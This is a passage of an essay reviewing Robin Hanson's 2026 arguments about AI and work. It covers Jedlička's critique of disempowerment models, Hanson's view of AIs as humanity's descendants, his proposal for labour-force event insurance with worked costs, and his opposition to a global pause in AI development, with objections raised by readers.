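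Some preparation can only happen later. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from AI that replaces workers to people who cannot afford to live, and concludes that much of the risk management has to come downstream, in how societies absorb AI and meet people's needs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people would organise, protest and fight, which could slow or reverse their loss of power. That makes a quiet loss of power less likely, but it isn't a reason to wait. Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank by making all its customers withdraw their money. His historical comparisons are only suggestive, but they show how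 a slowly developing technology could still produce a sudden crisis.

### Hanson's arguments in 2026

Hanson's main policy arguments in 2026 don't depend on a timescale, and they don't include the advice to save money and wait. When a reader asked in mid-2026 whether he had changed his mind, a reply on Overcoming Bias, apparently from Hanson, said the post had said nothing about timescales.

In February he argued on Overcoming Bias that most complaints about AI are complaints about the future, which AI might only bring sooner. Inventors have always had to pay for the resources they use, as data centres must now pay for electricity and water. Even before AI, people disputed who deserves credit for work done with tools. He thinks wages would eventually fall to subsistence even without AI, once some technology let populations grow as fast as wealth. He concluded that there is less point in thinking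 about AI in particular. The argument applies at any speed of change, but it gives too little weight to speed, since a family can adapt to the loss of a trade much more easily over three generations than over five years.

Hanson also argues that AIs are humanity's descendants, not its rivals. In his view, AIs inherit human values, including some respect for ancestors, because people make them from human texts. Each human generation has changed its values and eventually won its conflicts with the one before, and parents have supported their children anyway. Preventing AIs from doing the same would require unprecedented power over them. This line of thought predates the events of 2026, since *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (Carlsmith, 2024) is about Hanson's criticism of how people talk about AI risk.

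When a reader objected that evolution is full of descendants that destroyed their ancestors, the reply was that expecting an event means giving it more than a 50 percent chance. That is a poor test for whether to take a precaution, and Hanson himself recommends insurance against a 1 percent yearly chance of losing one's job. Another reply, which appears to be his, gives the deeper reason that a successful AI civilisation would have high value even without humans in it. People who reject that judgement could agree with him about every fact and still want much stronger safeguards.

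His insurance proposal is the most practical of the four arguments. An earlier post on Overcoming Bias explains how it would work.

1. Define the event, for example that the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in under ten years, before a set date.
2. Take a mixture of shares, bonds and property from around the world, and split it into two claims. One pays out if the event happens and the other if it doesn't.
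3. Sell the first claim to workers and the second to investors.

If investors put the chance at 5 percent, the first claim on $100 of assets costs about $5. The worker gets the assets if the event happens, and the investor who paid about $95 gets them if the date passes without it. Because the assets exist from the start, payment doesn't depend on an insurance company staying solvent. The price of the claims also gives a public estimate of the risk.

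Hanson calculated that, at a risk of 1 percent a year, insuring a $30,000 wage costs about $300 a year. That covers one year's pay, and replacing twenty years' pay would cost about $6,000 a year, a fifth of the wage, unless the assets bought as insurance rose sharply in value after machines took over.

Hanson says the plan makes sense whatever the timing, but it pays only if change is fast. About 62 percent of American adults are now in the labour force. If that share fell evenly to 10 percent over two centuries, the drop from 35 to 10 percent would take almost a hundred years, too slow for the claims ever to pay. They would also be worthless if AI displaced only 10 percent of jobs within a decade, which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, a noted sceptic of AI's effect on productivity, now thinks will probably happen, as he told Guggenheim (2026) in *AI’s Economic Reckoning*. Wage insurance,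 which a Carnegie Endowment paper advises governments to try out, would help with smaller losses. It usually tops up the pay of people who have had to take worse jobs.

Hanson also opposes a global pause in AI development. In mid-2026 he wrote on Overcoming Bias that regions that blocked big changes have done badly on average. He said that authorities with the power to block a change tend to block it indefinitely, and gave nuclear energy as the classic example. He also called the powers needed for a global pause "scary huge" and said that people learn about AI mostly by using it. These arguments don't depend on slow progress, and a pause would hardly be worth debating if human-level AI were centuries away.

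Giving a committee that much power is dangerous, but the historical evidence is weaker than it looks. As a reader pointed out, it comes from places that blocked a technology while others went ahead and showed what it could do. A global pause would leave no such places for comparison. Another reader argued that AI companies were making careless mistakes out of haste, and could avoid them by thinking more about safety methods they already had. A pause on training more powerful models would still let people use and study existing ones, and Hanson recommended in 2019 that safety work start from concrete systems like these.
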